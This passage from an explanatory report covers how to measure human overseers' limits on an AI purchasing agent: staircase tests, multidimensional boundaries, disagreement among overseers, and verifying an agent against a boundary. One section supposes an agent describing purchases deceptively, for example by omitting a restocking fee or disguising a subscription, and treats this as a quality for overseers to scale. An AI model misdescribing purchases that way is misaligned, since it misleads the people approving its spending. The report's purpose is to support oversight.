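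Adding a few extreme cases may also reduce the shift. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari reported in 2022 that the shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category covered a wider range. In the range-frequency example, with a 20% weight on rank, raising the largest purchase from $10,000 to about $48,000 would bring the boundary back to $200. With a 50% weight, the largest purchase would have to be about $2 billion. Extreme cases can therefore correct only a modest shift, and the experimenter wouldn't know the weight in advance.

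A more direct approach is to make the mix of cases resemble the overseer's actual work. The experimenter can surround each purchase near the threshold with routine ones that the overseer would accept. The cost rises quickly as refusals become rarer:

| Share of all cases the overseer refuses | Total cases for 25 judgments at the 50% threshold | Total cases for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 100 |
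| 20% | 63 | 250 |
| 10% | 125 | 500 |
| 5% | 250 | 1,000 |

The routine cases are still useful for checking carelessness. If the overseer accepts all 225 of them in the 250-case version, the experimenter can rule out a careless refusal rate above 1.3% at 95% confidence. But judging 250 cases in one sitting may cause the fatigue that the experimenter wants to avoid.

A company that already has an approval queue can avoid most of these extra cases by placing test purchases among the real requests. Lyu and colleagues mention medical studies in which researchers inserted known positive cases into clinicians' workflow. An overseer who handles 50 requests a week could judge five test purchases among them each week, for a total of 25 in five weeks. The overseer should know that some requests are tests, and the agent must not carry them out. The boundary could still move during those five weeks,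 but the overseer would at least judge under working conditions.

Interleaving two staircases, one starting low and the other high, prevents either direction from dominating. But it doesn't make unacceptable cases rarer, because both staircases still settle where the overseer refuses half the purchases.

Agreement between interleaved staircases is also weaker evidence than it looks. The overseer sees all the purchases as one sequence, so any effect of the range or mix of prices applies to both staircases, and both could converge on a boundary that the test created. A better check is to run the staircases in separate sessions with different ranges, for example $1 to $1,000 in one and $20 to $20,000 in the other. Because the boundary can also move between days, half the overseers should start with the lower range and half with the higher one.

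A company with time for only one test should probably use the realistic mix if it has an approval queue, and otherwise two interleaved staircases with anchors and no feedback. It should treat the staircase result as provisional and compare it with the overseer's first real decisions. If the overseer keeps refusing purchases well below the measured boundary, the company should lower the limit without waiting for another full measurement.

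## What if acceptability depends on more than one thing?

The purchasing agent's overseer may accept a $150 order of printer paper but refuse a $150 deposit that the company can't get back. They may accept a $900 deposit if it keeps the company's servers running. The acceptable sum depends on whether the company can reverse the purchase and how much it helps.

If the experimenter divides each of these two qualities into five levels, there are 25 combinations, each with its own threshold. At 25 judgments per threshold, the overseer has to make 625 judgments. A third quality with five levels would raise the total to 3,125, and a fourth would raise it to 15,625, which would take about 43 hours at ten seconds per judgment.

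An experimenter can use far fewer judgments by assuming that the thresholds are related. If that assumption is wrong, the experimenter will put parts of the boundary in the wrong place.

### Which qualities matter

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities behind people's judgments of AI. The paper is a revised version of the survey of 100 AI applications described earlier, with a final sample of 589 Americans. Each participant saw 12 applications and ticked which of five qualities applied: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. They then rated each application's acceptability from 1 to 7.

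Each application's score on a quality was the share of people who ticked that quality. The five scores predicted 91.4% of the variance in acceptability between applications, even though each prediction came from a model fitted without that application's rating. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

The 91.4% is for ratings averaged over roughly 71 people per application. Averaging removes most of the disagreement and noise, but an agent's limit has to fit one overseer. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, so even a perfect prediction of every average would explain little more than a third of that variance. The survey can therefore help an experimenter choose which qualities to vary, but it doesn't reliably show where a particular overseer's boundary lies.

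The qualities and the ratings also came from the same people, so someone who disliked an application may have ticked "dishonest" for that reason. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who found an application acceptable and those of people who didn't. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance in the averages.

Benefit mattered most for personal uses of AI, while dishonesty and unnaturalness mattered more in organizations. Weights measured for a home assistant therefore may not apply to a company's purchasing agent.

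People on opposite sides also agreed much more about risk than about benefit. Across applications, their risk scores correlated at 0.69 and their benefit scores at only 0.20. For purchases, the experimenter can state the refund terms as a fact but probably has to ask each overseer how helpful a purchase seems.

### A boundary with a simple shape

The cheapest assumption is that each quality shifts the threshold by a fixed amount per level, whatever the other qualities are. Let r be the level of reversibility and h the level of helpfulness, both from 0 to 4. Then

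ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(x − a − br − ch)

With a = 1.3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the threshold is $20 for a useless purchase with no refund. Each added level of reversibility multiplies it by 1.6, and each added level of helpfulness multiplies it by 2. The threshold is therefore $200 in the middle of the grid and $2,000 for a very helpful purchase with a full refund. The boundary is linear, meaning it is a flat surface when the sum spent is plotted on a log scale.

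An additive boundary is less restrictive. It allows the steps between levels to differ in size, as long as a change in helpfulness has the same effect at every level of reversibility. The table shows how many ideally placed judgments each assumption requires to locate thresholds as precisely as 25 judgments apiece would:

| Qualities besides the sum | Separate thresholds | Additive | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
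| 1 | 125 | 125 | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 225 | 75 |
| 3 | 3,125 | 325 | 100 |
| 4 | 15,625 | 425 | 125 |

Each total is the number of unknowns multiplied by the 25 judgments that each one requires. Two qualities with separate thresholds have 25 unknowns, an additive boundary has nine and a linear one has three. In the linear case, the experimenter should use only the most extreme combinations of reversibility and helpfulness, because these give the most information about the tilt of the surface.

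The linear assumption fails if the qualities interact. Suppose helpfulness doesn't matter when the company can't get its money back, so the threshold for a very helpful purchase without a refund is $20 instead of $316. The best linear fit to the four corners would put this threshold at $40, a price at which the overseer would refuse 82% of such purchases rather than the predicted 50%. The fit would also be off by a factor of two at the other three corners.

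With 75 corner judgments, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that misplaces each corner by a factor of 1.35. Corner judgments can't show whether the surface bends between the corners, so the experimenter should add about 25 judgments in the middle of the grid. That makes 100 ideal judgments, or about 150 with staircases.

The cautious limit needs another check because the overseer may judge some kinds of purchases less consistently than others. For a useless purchase without a refund, the 5% threshold is about $5 if β is 5 but 67 cents if β is 2.

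Machine learning researchers call this problem active learning of halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. According to *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017), the number of judgments needed grows as d ln(1/ε) if the judgments contain no errors. Here d is the number of dimensions and ε is the share of cases that the estimated boundary may put on the wrong side. This rate leaves out constant factors and holds only for suitable distributions of cases, but it means that an extra dimension adds to the number of judgments instead of multiplying it.

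Descriptions of purchases often vary in dozens of ways, but an overseer may care about only three of them. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (2020) gives a method for this case. The number of answers it needs grows in proportion to s/(1 − 2η)⁴, where s is the number of dimensions that matter and η is the highest chance of a wrong answer. The total number of dimensions affects this number only through logarithms. However, raising η from 20% to 40% multiplies the formula by 81, and the formula grows without limit as η approaches 50%, which happens near an overseer's boundary.

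*Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) covers answers that become noisier toward the boundary. It cites a lower limit on the number of judgments that grows as d(1/ε)^(2 − 2q), where q describes how quickly the noise fades with distance. Here ε counts only errors beyond the unavoidable ones. For a curve that crosses 50% in a nearly straight line, as the logistic does, q is 1/2 and the limit grows as d/ε. Halving the distance between the estimated and true boundaries cuts the extra errors to a quarter, so the number of judgments quadruples, as with a single threshold.

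### Sharing answers between similar cases

An experimenter who doesn't trust a flat boundary can assume only that similar cases get similar answers. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole surfaces, expresses this. As in Ou's model of a supervisor's approvals, every case has a hidden score that sets the probability of a refusal. The correlation between two cases' scores depends on the distance d between them, often as

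e^(−d² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ sets how far away an answer still affects the model's estimates. If ℓ is two levels of helpfulness, learning the exact score at one level reduces the uncertainty about the next level by 53%. The reduction is 20% two levels away and 1% four levels away. The model smooths over real jumps in the boundary if ℓ is too long, and almost every combination needs its own judgments if ℓ is too short.

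Owen, Browder and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics*, built this approach into AEPsych, a free software package. It needs no grid over the extra dimensions and no formula for how they interact with the stimulus's intensity, and the number of trials it needs grows less than exponentially with the number of dimensions. A rule that chose cases to locate the threshold found it substantially faster than rules that chose cases to learn the whole curve.

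Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues used a similar assumption to map the smallest color differences people can see, which researchers had long considered impractical because there are so many combinations of colors. Their model assumes that the noise in color vision changes smoothly from one color to the next. Nobody has shown that an overseer's tolerance changes as smoothly between kinds of purchases.

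Choosing the cases also becomes harder with more dimensions. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compared seven adaptive rules with quasi-random sampling, which spreads cases evenly regardless of the answers. All seven rules beat quasi-random sampling with two dimensions, but several did no better or clearly worse with six and eight.

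The unsuccessful rules tended to choose too many cases near the edges of the space. Some choose the case whose own classification an answer would improve most, and a model's uncertainty is usually highest for extreme cases. On the six-dimensional problem, one such rule put 99% of its cases near an edge, compared with 47% for quasi-random sampling. For the purchasing agent, this could mean repeatedly asking about useless, non-refundable purchases at the top of the price range.

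The most reliable rules instead estimated how much an answer would reveal about the whole boundary. Letham and colleagues explain that a boundary in many dimensions is a large surface, so finding it requires cases from all over the space. They recommend including random or quasi-random sampling in every comparison of methods. A company whose boundary has many dimensions could reasonably do the same by showing some overseers evenly spread cases, to check that the adaptive method is worth using.

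### Replacing the formula with a neural network

*NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) uses a small neural network to learn the surface. The network is retrained after every answer and outputs a probability for each possible case. The software chooses the next case by combining four scores, which favor cases where the surface is steep, the network's prediction is uncertain, few earlier cases lie nearby, or an answer would change the network's predictions the most. It also picks some cases at random, half of them at first and 5% by the end. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a length scale, but the method still assumes that the answers are independent and that the boundary doesn't move.

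Bruin and colleagues tested NEST on people looking for faint patterns on a screen. One of their experiments repeated an earlier study that had measured 162 combinations separately, at about 31 trials each. The table includes the 1,000 answers that one of Letham's co-authors gave about patterns varying in eight properties:

| Dimensions, including intensity | Method | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|
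| 3 | NEST | 354 |
| 5 | NEST | 731 |
| 5 | Separate thresholds | about 5,000 |
| 8 | Quasi-random cases | 1,000 |

With five dimensions, NEST cut the number of trials by a factor of nearly seven and the time from about four hours to between 60 and 80 minutes. Only six people took part in the three-dimensional experiment and five in the five-dimensional one. Letham and colleagues collected the 1,000 answers in the last row to build a realistic simulation, so that figure doesn't show that 1,000 are enough.

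The purchasing example has three dimensions: the sum, reversibility and helpfulness. An overseer who answers yes or no might need fewer than 354 judgments, because these experiments used forced choices, where guessing is right half the time. For a logistic curve, the best-placed forced choice gives 36% as much information as the best-placed yes/no answer. But overseers may judge purchases less consistently than people judge patterns on a screen, which would increase the number needed.

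Bruin and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated observers. The figures below add up the error in the predicted probabilities over a whole run. The runs and test problems differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Dimensions | NEST | Best Gaussian-process method | QUEST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7 | 26.1 | not tested |
| 4 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 110.7 |
| 6 | 246.5 | 284.4 | not tested |
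| 8 | 371.4 | 328.8 | not tested |

With eight dimensions, the best Gaussian-process method improved faster at first, but NEST had the smaller error by the end. QUEST+ did best on problems with one or two dimensions when it had the right formula for the curve. These results support trying the linear boundary first for a purchasing agent, and switching to a flexible method if the checks in the middle and at the corners fail.

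### Putting deceptiveness on a scale

An overseer may care about how deceptively the agent describes its purchases as well as how much it spends. Unlike money, deceptiveness has no unit. One description might leave out a restocking fee, and another might present a yearly subscription as a single payment. The experimenter has to use more human judgments to place such descriptions on a scale before looking for a boundary.

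The experimenter can show two descriptions at a time and ask which is more deceptive. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then gives each description a score s:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Software finds the scores that best fit all the answers. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, their scores are one unit apart, and 88% corresponds to two units. If everyone chooses A, the distance between A and B can't be estimated from those answers, so the experimenter has to add examples that fall between them.

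Ranking ten examples takes at least 22 comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake, and comparing every pair once takes 45. Measuring the distances between examples takes more comparisons. Suppose the deceptiveness scale is four units long, like the money scale, and the overseer is equally consistent on it, with β = 5. Both impressions in a comparison are noisy, so comparing a new example with a similar one of known position gives less than half as much information as a yes/no judgment at the threshold. Placing an example with a standard error of 0.2 units takes about nine such comparisons, or 180 for 20 examples. Halving the error would raise the total to 720.

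The remaining error in the scale carries over to the boundary. If N ideal yes/no judgments are spread over m examples near the boundary, and each example's position has a standard error of τ, the variance of the estimated threshold is roughly

4/(β²N) + τ²/m

More yes/no judgments reduce only the first term. With τ = 0.2 and β = 5, the standard errors are:

| Examples near the boundary | 100 judgments | 1,000 judgments |
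|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| Any number, with an exact scale | 0.040 | 0.013 |

If 20 examples cover the whole scale evenly, only about five lie close to the boundary. Collecting ten times as many judgments on those five would hardly help. The experimenter should find the boundary roughly, then write and scale more examples near it.

Other people could make the comparisons if they largely agree with the overseer about what is deceptive. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, dishonesty scores from people who accepted an application correlated at 0.59 with scores from people who rejected it, which suggests considerable but incomplete agreement. Those scores also contain error. With about 71 people per application, a score near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

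The company should describe the resulting boundary with examples, such as "between leaving out a restocking fee and hiding a subscription". A score of 2.3 would mean little to anyone and would change if the experimenter rescaled the axis. The agent will also produce descriptions that were not in the test. Someone has to place each new kind on the scale before the boundary applies to it, so part of the work of building the scale continues after the measurement.

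### When both too little and too much are unacceptable

Some behaviors have two boundaries. An assistant that never asks for permission may do something harmful, while one that asks about everything is hardly worth using. Suppose an overseer's thresholds are 5 and 40 requests per 100 actions. They would refuse most frequencies below 5 as too few and most above 40 as too many. If the two objections are independent, then

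P(acceptable) = P(not too few) × P(not too many)

With β = 5 on a log scale for both objections, the overseer would still refuse 18% of the time at the best frequency, about 14 requests. If the thresholds were 10 and 20, they would refuse 54% of the time even at the best frequency. An inconsistent overseer with narrow tolerances may have no frequency that they usually accept.

An ordinary staircase can fail badly when the assistant might ask either too often or too rarely. If it starts at 80 requests and lowers the frequency after each refusal, it will settle near 40. If it starts at 2, the overseer refuses because the assistant asks too rarely, and the staircase lowers the frequency further.

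The simplest remedy is to let the overseer answer "too few", "about right" or "too many". As the frequency increases, "too many" becomes steadily more likely and "too few" steadily less likely, so the experimenter can run a separate staircase to find each boundary. When the two boundaries are far apart, this takes about 50 judgments, compared with 25 for a single boundary.

With several dimensions, the acceptable region can have a more complicated shape. Bruin and colleagues simulated a ring-shaped region in two dimensions. NEST's total error was 48, compared with 61 for the best Gaussian-process method. Gaussian-process methods that wrongly assumed a linear and additive structure had errors of 103 to 150, roughly two to three times NEST's.

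Sometimes a two-sided boundary appears only because the question combines different cases. The overseer may want the agent to ask about every purchase above $52 and none below it. If 14 of this month's 100 purchases are above $52, 14 requests is the right number. If next month has 30 such purchases, 14 requests would be too few, although the overseer's view hasn't changed. If the overseer judges individual purchases instead of the number of requests, the problem is again a search for one spending threshold.

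### When a written rule works better

An overseer may refuse gift cards for strangers whether they cost $1 or $1,000, so there is no threshold to find. Including gift cards in a fitted surface can also distort the rest of it. For example, a Gaussian process that uses only the amount spent, reversibility and helpfulness would treat the refusal of a $5 gift card as evidence that a $5 box of pens is unacceptable.

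People seem to judge some uses of AI by rules. *Why (Not) Use AI?*, a later version of the survey by Mun and colleagues, found that rule-based reasoning was common when people judged a use unacceptable. People agreed more when they used the same type of reasoning, such as weighing costs and benefits. The survey covered broad uses, such as an AI lawyer, so it is only indirect evidence of how an overseer judges single purchases.

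The experimenter can look for rules by asking the overseer what they would never accept, then testing each rule on the cases most likely to break it. An overseer who says "no gift cards" may still accept a $25 card for a colleague's farewell party. If the overseer instead refuses all ten of a varied set of tempting examples, their refusal rate for such cases is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. This test takes ten judgments, compared with about 25 for adding another quality to a linear boundary.

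A rule works best when the overseer's judgment depends on the kind of purchase and hardly at all on the sum. If the overseer keeps making exceptions for small amounts or unusually helpful purchases, the experimenter should measure a threshold for that category instead. With three rules, the purchasing agent's overseer would give about 30 judgments to test them and 100 ideal judgments to locate and check a linear boundary for everything else. The experimenter should test the rules first so that forbidden purchases can be left out when fitting the boundary.

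## Whose boundary is it when overseers disagree?

A company's purchasing agent may answer to many people, and they won't all have a $200 threshold. Suppose their thresholds follow a bell curve on the log scale, centered on $200 with a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units. About two-thirds of the overseers then have thresholds between $63 and $632, and the two managers at $50 and $800 fall just outside that range. Suppose also that each person is as consistent as the overseer in the running example, with β = 5. Nobody appears to have measured this spread in thresholds for judgments of AI behavior, so the 0.5 is an assumption.

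### What a pooled curve hides

If an analyst fits one curve to everyone's answers, the estimated threshold is $200, but the estimated β is about 2.9 instead of 5. The slope is lower because the variance within each person's answers adds to the variance between people. A logistic curve with slope β has a variance of π²/(3β²), which is 0.13 for β = 5. The spread between people adds 0.5², or 0.25. The total of 0.38 is the variance of a logistic curve with a slope of about 2.9.

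Disagreement between people accounts for about two-thirds of the pooled curve's variance, even though the curve looks like that of one person who is unsure about everything from $50 to $800. This matters because clearer descriptions might help someone who is unsure but won't settle a disagreement.

An experimenter can tell the two situations apart by asking the same people about the same purchase twice. A single person with a slope of 2.9 would contradict themselves half the time on a $200 purchase. The people in the group would contradict themselves only 26% of the time, even though two of them would disagree with each other half the time. This check works only if the analyst knows who gave each answer.

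Pooling also makes the result look too precise. An analyst who treats 2,500 answers from 100 people as independent answers from one person could report a 95% interval of about ±6%. The real interval is about ±26%, because another 100 people would have a somewhat different average.

The cautious limit changes too. The overseer in the middle of the group refuses 5% of $52 purchases, but the group as a whole refuses 17%. To cut the group's average refusal rate to 5%, the company would have to lower the limit to about $20.

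### More people or more judgments each?

If N people give n judgments each, the standard error of the group's average threshold is

√((σ_b² + σ_w²/n) / N)

Here σ_b is the spread between people and σ_w²/n is the error variance of one person's estimate. For ideal judgments and β = 5, σ_w² is 4/β², or 0.16. With 100 people, increasing the number of judgments per person from 25 to 100 lowers the standard error only from 0.0506 to 0.0502. Collecting the same 10,000 judgments from 400 people, 25 each, lowers it to 0.0253.

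The table divides a smaller budget of 2,500 judgments in five ways:

| People | Judgments each | Standard error | Factor by which the 95% interval extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.500 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.100 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.051 | 1.26 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.033 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.024 | 1.11 |

The table leaves out the cost of recruiting people and explaining the task. If that costs as much as c judgments per person, the earlier session-length formula gives 0.8√c judgments each, or eight when c is 100. Five or eight judgments would be enough only if they fell near the person's threshold from the start, and an adaptive method needs several answers to find it. About 15 to 25 judgments per person is therefore more realistic.

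When only one overseer's boundary matters, it is better to collect many judgments from that person than a few from each of many people. If the finance director alone decides what the agent may spend, 100 judgments from the director locate that boundary to within a factor of 1.2. Judgments from colleagues would hardly help, because the company would learn less about the director from the group's exact average than from a single well-placed question to the director. Measuring someone's slope or rate of careless answers also takes many judgments from that person.

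The formula changes again when the company can measure everyone whose view counts. Suppose a board of seven sets the limit by averaging its members' thresholds. With 25 judgments from each member, the board's average has a standard error of 0.03, because every member has been measured. If the same seven people were a sample from a large staff, the standard error would be 0.19.

### What 100 people thought of 150 prompts

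Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the judgments of AI harm in *PLURIHARMS* specifically to study disagreement. They started with 5,692 risky requests to AI systems and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, for a total of 62,612 prompts. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts on varied subjects, aiming for 64% from the three middle levels of harm and 2% from the two extremes.

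The final data come from 100 Americans, each of whom rated all 150 prompts. For each prompt, they imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful answer and rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather was the example for the low end of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking was the example for the high end. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the scale.

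Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Features of the raters, such as education, political views and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% on their own and 6.9% when a model included combinations of them. A model with both kinds of features explained 30.7%.

These percentages cover only part of the variation due to prompts and people. Someone may rate everything 20 points higher than average for reasons no questionnaire recorded, and the 2.3% would not include that difference. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so the data can't fully separate lasting disagreement from people's inconsistency over time.

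Prediction tests give better evidence that individual differences are real. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 25.4 points when the examples were the group's average ratings and 19.6 points, or 23% lower, when they were the person's own. Noise in the ratings alone could not produce this improvement.

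Part of the improvement may just reflect differences in how people use the rating scale, since one person's 60 can be another's 80. Participants also weren't asked which answers the AI should refuse to give, so the experiment didn't measure boundaries. But an experimenter could run a staircase along the 11 versions of each request, after checking their order with people. The check is needed because the intended harm levels correlated with the human ratings at only 0.59.

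### How many people should judge each case?

Safety datasets usually contain three to five judgments per case, and researchers often keep only the majority answer. If 30% of all overseers would refuse a certain case, a panel of five would accept it by majority 84% of the time, and any refusals would be missing from the record. Keeping all five answers wouldn't help much, because the standard error of the refusal rate would be 20 percentage points. With 100 people, it would be under five points. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this loss of information with two comments that have the same majority label, although the ratings for one lean much more clearly toward "toxic".

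Full agreement is rare in such data. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four collections of online messages that people had rated for problems such as hate speech and violence. Raters were unanimous on 2%, 11% and 36% of messages in the three collections with five or six raters per message, and on 0.5% in the fourth, which had about 32. They used scales of four or five levels, so they would have agreed more often on a yes/no question.

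Several recent studies examine whether a fixed number of ratings is better spent on more cases or on more people per case. They aim to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one, which is a different problem from locating a boundary. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated such comparisons using patterns from five real datasets. The best number of people per case depended mainly on the measure. One or a few usually worked best for measuring agreement with the majority answer, while more than ten was usually better for measures that compare the full spread of answers.

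One of the datasets was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For one measure of the full spread of judgments, 500 ratings were enough, about 80 for each of only six conversations. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise concluded from seven datasets that as many as 100 responses per case can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more cases.

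These simulations treated every answer as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by drawing people at random, each with all their answers. In DICES-350, the best number of people per conversation then rose from 40 to 100 for a measure of the full spread. In a collection of online comments that people had judged in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare majority answers reliably rose from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave each answer therefore makes results look more precise than they are, just as pooling overseers into one curve does.

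Small panels remain common. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) uses three human judgments per case to test whether an AI judge can stand in for people. It recommends at least 100 cases, and its results took more cases to stabilize when people disagreed more. Three people per case may be enough to evaluate an AI judge overall, but not to show what share of overseers would refuse a particular case.

A severity scale makes the problem easier. If 100 overseers judge 25 purchases each, they don't all need to judge the same sums, because answers at $150 also provide information about $200. Separate images or conversations aren't connected by a scale like this. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety judgments of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, with each person judging about 55 pairs. That many judgments would be plenty to locate a person's spending threshold, but the pairs differ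 in kind as well as in severity.

### Learning about one overseer from the others

A hierarchical model, suggested earlier for combining one overseer's sessions, can also combine different overseers. It avoids the choice between pooling everyone's answers and analyzing each person alone, because it estimates each person's threshold and the group's spread together:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(x − α_i), where α_i follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_b

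The first part is the usual logistic curve, with a separate threshold α_i for person i. The second part describes how thresholds vary across the group. Each person's estimate is then roughly a weighted average of their own result and the group mean, with this weight on their own result:

w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/n)

Suppose an overseer's 25 judgments give an estimate of $80 and the group mean is $200. If people differ widely, with σ_b = 0.5, the weight on the overseer's own estimate, w, is 0.98 and the combined estimate rises only to $82. If they differ little, with σ_b = 0.1, w is 0.61 and the combined estimate rises to $114, because in a group that similar, an $80 result is more likely to be partly due to chance.

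In *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics*, a study of how people sense their heartbeat and breathing, Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers often estimate each person's threshold and then treat the estimates as exact. This ignores the estimates' uncertainty and can distort the group results. For example, if the true spread of overseers' boundaries (σ_b) is 0.1 and each overseer gives 25 judgments, the separate estimates will have a spread of about 0.13. The overseers will seem to disagree more than they do, and the strictest will seem stricter than they are.

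Rouder and Mehrvarz tested a hierarchical model on 50 simulated people, using 30 answers from each person's staircase. The model reduced the typical error by 17% compared with averaging the stimulus levels. They also reanalyzed tests in which 300 people compared the sizes of circles and the lengths of lines. The original researchers had averaged each person's last four reversals, and the resulting thresholds on the two tasks correlated at 0.11. With the hierarchical model, the correlation was 0.79, partly because the model used more of the answers.

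An adaptive method can use the group's distribution as its prior for a new overseer. The saving depends on the prior's spread, so a group prior helps little unless people are similar. *Evaluation of the precision of contrast sensitivity function assessment* cites an efficiency gain of about 30% from updating the prior after each person in a test of contrast vision. If the same were true of overseers, 19 judgments could replace 25.

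The saving could be much larger for a cautious limit, where most of the judgments are needed because the slope is unknown. Courtin and colleagues use a model that estimates each person's slope and lapse rate, and how much both vary across the group. If overseers' slopes typically differ by only 10%, using the group's average slope adds an error of about 0.06 log10 units to the 5% limit. That is less than the error of 0.08 that remains after 25 ideal judgments, so the company could skip measuring each overseer's slope.

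A group prior can mislead when the group has distinct camps. If half the managers have thresholds near $50 and half near $800, a single bell curve pulls the estimates for both halves toward $200, where almost nobody's threshold lies. The experimenter should plot the individual estimates first and, if they form two clusters, give each cluster its own distribution. The sample also has to be large enough to measure the spread. With 20 people and a measured σ_b of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.73.

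*Knowing what to know* points out that using earlier participants' data can be unfair in settings such as educational tests. An overseer could similarly object if colleagues' answers pulled their recorded boundary upward. When the result will count as the overseer's own view, the company can leave the group prior out of the final estimate.

### Which boundary should the agent follow?

If each manager has a separate budget, the agent can follow each manager's limit. A shared budget needs a single limit. A survey can show what limit each rule for setting it would produce, but choosing the rule means deciding whose objections should count.

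The median gives every overseer equal weight. If all overseers prefer the limit closest to their own threshold, the median would beat any other limit in a majority vote. It is also hard to manipulate, because an overseer whose $400 threshold is already above the median can't raise it by pretending to accept $10,000. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on how much harm the stricter half expects. The company needs about 165 people making 25 judgments each to locate the median to within a factor of 1.25.

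The strictest boundary makes sense when a mistake is irreversible and everyone affected has a right to refuse, for example if the agent could sell data that belongs to all of them. But this boundary depends on how many people the company asks. In the example group, the strictest of ten people would typically have a threshold of $34, the strictest of 100 about $11, and the strictest of 1,000 about $5. A sample can't locate the strictest boundary, so the company has to measure everyone who holds a veto. One careless person could also set the limit for everyone, so the experimenter should retest the strictest few and use only the new answers.

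A less extreme rule is to respect the thresholds of 95% of overseers, which gives a limit of $30. Locating this point as precisely as the median takes about 470 people, because few overseers have thresholds near it.

A protected minority may deserve the deciding vote when it bears most of the harm. Suppose a tenth of the staff depend on equipment that a bad purchase could disable, and their median threshold is $50, while everyone else's is $200. The median for the whole staff is then $178, so the minority's objections barely affect it. Measuring the minority's median takes about 165 of its members, assuming they differ among themselves as much as other people do. A random sample would need about 1,650 people to include that many.

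The company should define this minority by who bears the harm, because the personal traits in PluriHarms explained so little of the variation in people's ratings. It also shouldn't fill gaps in the sample with a language model's guesses. Lai and colleagues tested four small models, and all of them consistently matched some demographic groups less well than others.

The best argument for an appointed authority is accountability. A finance director answers for the budget, may know about risks that other staff don't, and can explain or revise the limit. But the director may have a conflict of interest or know little about the people a purchase affects. Measuring the director's boundary to within a factor of 1.25 takes 66 ideal judgments from one person, or about 100 with a staircase procedure.

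An authority can also write rules for others to apply. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) distinguishes trained raters, who follow guidelines, from members of the public, who express their own views of safety. If trained raters disagree, someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and more training may help. Training members of the public to agree would remove the differences that a survey of their views is meant to measure.

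| Rule | Whom to measure | People | Ideal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | a random sample of overseers | 165 | about 4,100 |
| Limit within 95% of overseers' thresholds | a random sample of overseers | 470 | about 11,800 |
| Strictest | everyone with a veto | all of them | 25 each, plus retests |
| Protected minority's median | a random sample of the minority | 165 | about 4,100 |
| Appointed authority | that person | 1 | 66 |

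The company should choose the rule before it sees any thresholds. In the example, the rules give limits from $11 to $200, so someone choosing afterward could pick the rule that gives the limit they want. If the agent spends only the company's money, the person responsible for the budget should probably set the limit. If a purchase could harm people who have no say over the budget, that limit should not exceed their boundary.

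## Is it cheaper to check an AI against the boundary than to map it?

Suppose a purchasing agent always buys on its own up to a fixed limit and always asks about larger sums. Finding that limit to within 0.16 log10 units takes five questions, as it did for the perfectly consistent overseer. Checking that the limit lies between $178 and $237 takes only two, one to test whether the agent buys at $178 and one to test whether it asks at $237.

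Checking an AI against the overseer's boundary can take fewer judgments than locating the boundary, but the company has to know beforehand which answers are right. Locating the boundary to within a factor of 1.4 takes at least 25 judgments. Checking whether an AI stays within it can take a handful of questions or several hundred cases, depending on what the company assumes about the AI. Telling which of two similar AIs is better can take thousands of judgments.

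### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot with as few questions as possible. They describe the person's values with a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation s the robot can be in. In the simplest version this function is explicit and linear:

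R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φ is a feature of the situation, and its weight w is how much it matters to the person. In one test world, a robot crosses a grid to reach a green goal square. The goal adds 50 points, each white square subtracts 1 and each water square subtracts 50.

The robot has its own weights, w′. Suppose that a is the best action in some square by the person's reward function, and b is a worse one. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the totals of each feature that the robot can expect to collect after each action if it then follows the person's best plan, with later squares counting for less. The test requires that

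w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

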